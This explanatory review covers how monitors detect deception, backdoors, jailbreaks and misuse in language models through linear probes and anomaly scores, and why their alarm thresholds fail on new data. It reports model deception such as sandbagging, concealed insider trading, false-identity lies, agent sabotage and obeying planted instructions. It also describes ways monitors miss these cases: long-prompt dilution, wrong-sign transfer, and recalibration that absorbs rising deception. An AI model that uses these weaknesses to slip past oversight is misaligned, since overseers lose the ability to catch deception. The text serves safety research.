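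### How the backdoor experiments chose their trusted set

For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 5,000 clean images from the standard test set and used half as the trusted set and half to guide the parameter sampling. The normal images for the evaluation came from the rest of the test set. For the language models, the trusted set was 313 clean texts from the same collection as the normal test texts.

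In the functional attribution tests, the trusted and normal test examples differed only by chance. Johnston and colleagues tested their detectors on harder questions, new names and sometimes a reversal of the usual answers. The near-perfect AUROCs for functional attribution therefore can't be compared directly with the Mahalanobis distance's lower averages on the quirky models.

The trusted set can be small. Against one CIFAR-10 attack, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. The set can also contain some mistakes, which matters because a broad trusted set is hard to keep clean. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the basic score and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that compares each input with its best-matching class. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

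In another check, closer to the mismatch in the quirky experiments, the researchers added random noise to the trusted images to imitate collecting them with a poor camera. At the highest noise level, the basic score still had an AUROC of 0.985, but the version that uses classes, which had done better with a matching trusted set, fell to 0.717.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested functional attribution on a quirky addition model and separated Alice's examples from Bob's with an AUROC of 1.0. They used the batch version of their method on the easy form of the test, with only two names and no change in difficulty. Johnston and colleagues' detectors had already reached 1.000 on addition with more names and harder questions, so the result shows that functional attribution can work on a quirky model, but not that it works better than those detectors. Llama's city and sentiment questions would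 be a more informative test, where the model had learned Bob's rules and the Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing.

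## Setting the alarm threshold of a deception probe

Detectors built only on trusted examples have to work without labelled anomalies. If researchers have examples of both honest and deceptive replies, they can train a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations. For a reply of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, a common version averages over the tokens:

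$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that deceptive replies score high and honest ones score low.

The result depends on two baselines. The contrast set, the labelled examples that the probe learns to separate, determines $w$. A second dataset, usually of ordinary conversations, determines the alarm threshold for $s$.

Probes matter more now because reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, although the problems take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that take about 6 minutes,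 according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

### What the probe learns from its contrast set

In a simplified example, one coordinate of the activations is 1 when the model intends to mislead and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when it is telling a story, as in role-play, and 0 otherwise. A simple probe uses as its weights the average activations on deceptive examples minus the average on honest ones. If the deceptive examples are all stories, with an average of $(1, 1)$, and the honest ones are plain facts, with an average of $(0, 0)$, the weights are $(1, 1)$. A harmless story then scores 1, the same as a plain lie. If the honest examples are stories too, their average is $(0, 1)$, so the weights become $(1, 0)$ and the harmless story scores 0.

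In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a contrast set of simple facts, a method that Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe and build on in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The model processes each statement twice, once after being told to pretend to be an honest person and once after being told to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't rely on whether the finished statement is true.

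Despite this simple training data, the original probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on more elaborate deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a test (sandbagging). However, later work found that such probes, like the first probe in the example above, often flag fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on the language model Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and no other choice explained more than 2.7%. Across ten deception datasets, the default pair of instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a game where the prompt tells the model to convince someone of a falsehood, but 0.518 on sandbagging. On one test of lying under pressure it scored 0.374, which means the probe tended to rate lies as more honest than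 honest replies.

Choosing the best of 23 more specific pairs for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. This figure is optimistic because the choice relied on the test results, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that people can choose a good pair in advance if they know what kind of deception to expect.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested transfer on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by language models. They compared a probe trained on other data with probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. The second kind read the activations after a follow-up question that asked whether the last reply was deceptive, so the comparison isn't exact. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral Small 3.1 24B:

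| Lie | Trained on other data | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The activations therefore contain information about all four kinds of lie, but a probe trained on other data can use the wrong direction. Reversing its sign would turn the 0.13 into 0.87, but also the 0.84 into 0.16. Choosing the correct sign requires labelled lies of the kind the probe is meant to detect.

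Counting only the lies a probe catches can hide this failure. At its default threshold, the transferred probe caught 76% of the lies in the third row. The area under its ROC curve must then be at least $0.76 \times (1 - \mathrm{FPR})$, where FPR is the fraction of honest replies flagged at that threshold. Since the area was 0.31, the probe must have flagged at least 59% of the honest replies.

Good labels are hard to get. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model playing a deceptive character may be following instructions, and that a prompt meant to induce lying may change what the model believes. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding to the name without aiming to mislead her. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have too few clear examples of strategic deception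 to show that any detector works on it. The default contrast set has this problem too, because its deceptive half consists of instructions to pretend.

### False alarms in a million conversations

Suppose 100 of a million conversations are deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 10,500.

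The 1% false positive rate also has to hold for real conversations. If the threshold is set on a chat dataset but 5% of honest real conversations exceed it, perhaps because users ask for more fiction, false alarms rise to about 50,000. The probe still catches 95 deceptive conversations, and its AUROC on the original test data hasn't changed.

Catching 95% is also a generous assumption for some probes. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false positive rate on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate. Catching 18.9% in the example above would mean 19 true alarms instead of 95. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a probe for whether an agent would carry out instructions an attacker had planted. It had an AUROC of 0.922, yet caught none of 38 cases at the threshold chosen for 5% false alarms.

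*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more favourable results. On each agent, the best probe flagged more sabotage steps at a 1% false positive rate than a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3. This is good evidence that probes can compete with other monitors at low false positive rates, but even a 1% rate produces the 10,000 false alarms in the example.

### How thresholds carry over to new data

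Setting a threshold is difficult partly because it takes many normal examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that one needs at least 59 to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5%. If 5% of normal conversations exceed a threshold, the chance that 59 independent ones all fall below it is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. The same formula gives 299 examples for a limit of 1%.

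This guarantee holds only if future conversations come from the same distribution. In the test with planted instructions, thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from probes that look for harmful requests instead of deception, since their thresholds face the same problem. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, trained linear probes to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They set a threshold for 5% false alarms using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to prompts from real users in two other collections, ToxicChat and WildChat. They also tried setting the threshold on ToxicChat:

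| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | False alarms on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

False alarms were 2.5 to 5 times as common as intended, so the fivefold rise in the million-conversation example is at the high end of that range. Some of the WildChat prompts could have been real attacks, but removing those with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference for the detectors in general.

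The two baselines also affected each other. The harmless half of the probes' contrast set included other prompts from Dolly, the dataset used to set the threshold. Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, so the threshold was too low for real traffic. Using a different dataset for the threshold would have exposed the problem.

A threshold set on difficult harmless examples can also be stricter than intended on ordinary use. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small recurrent network to read the activations of the language model Beam and flag help with cyberattacks. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless but challenging agent sessions. The network flagged 5.44% of similar sessions in the test set, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A service used only for coding could lower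 the threshold to catch more misuse and still flag at most 5% of its harmless sessions.

The length of the input matters as well. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report on probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained these probes and set their thresholds on short prompts, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They then tested them on long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens for ordinary traffic:

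| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens (linear probe) | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes a short attack. If 1,000 tokens of an attack score 2 each and the other 899,000 tokens score −1, the average is −0.997, almost the same as without the attack. Taking the highest score instead causes more false alarms on longer prompts, because each extra token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each harmless token independently has a one in 100,000 chance of exceeding it, the probe flags about 1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts but practically every harmless 900,000-token prompt.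 Repeated checks on an agent also make a false alarm more likely. With a 5% false positive rate per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent checks is 40%.

The probe in the last row averages over short stretches and then takes the highest average. This largely solved the problem without any training on long prompts. Improving the probe can therefore help its threshold carry over to new data, but Google DeepMind's researchers found no design that was best on every kind of new data.

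### Recalibrating, splitting or ranking

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate the threshold on live traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues found that this brought the false positive rate close to 5%, but the share of jailbreaks caught on Llama 2 fell from 95.4% to 70.5%. The earlier threshold caught more jailbreaks but had a higher false positive rate on real traffic, so recalibration exposed a tradeoff that already existed.

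Separate thresholds for different domains can recover some of the loss. A single threshold for coding and fiction has to be high enough for fiction, which is higher than code needs. Alfano and colleagues use different thresholds for users' requests and the model's replies because harmless examples of the two have different score distributions. But each domain needs its own normal examples. Ten domains with a 1% limit would need at least 2,990 examples in total, and someone would have to decide which domain a conversation belongs to.

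Instead of using a fixed threshold, a team can review as many of the highest-scoring conversations as it has time for. This suits investigations after the fact better than blocking a harmful action as it happens. Alternatively, a larger model can do the first review. Kramár and colleagues sent the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of cases in which their probe was least certain. The combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the uncertainty in this result was large.

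In the example with 95 true and 10,000 false alarms, a second check that kept 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones would leave about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones. This assumes that the probe and the second check make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if the same kinds of fiction cause false alarms in both.

Recalibrating on live traffic is also risky because the traffic may contain the behaviour the probe is meant to catch. Suppose a team regularly resets the threshold to flag the top 1% of conversations, and a model update raises the number of deceptive conversations from 100 to 20,000 per million. The probe still raises 10,000 alarms per million conversations, so the alarm rate doesn't reveal the change, and it misses at least half of the deceptive conversations. With the old threshold, alarms would have risen from about 10,000 to 28,800.

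The baseline would absorb a gradual change even more easily. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tests monitors on otherwise ordinary traffic in which attacks slowly rise to 30% of the total. Running a regularly recalibrated deception probe on such data would show how much it misses.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), a study of attacks on computer networks, recommends recalibrating when the data have measurably drifted, not at fixed intervals. It also advises checking the alarm rate on clean traffic before treating a rise in alarms as an attack. For a deception probe, this would mean keeping a set of conversations that people have reviewed and using only those to set new thresholds. The team could also keep the old threshold running alongside the new one. If alarms under the old threshold nearly triple, as in the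 example, someone has to read a random sample of the newly flagged conversations to learn whether the users or the model has changed.
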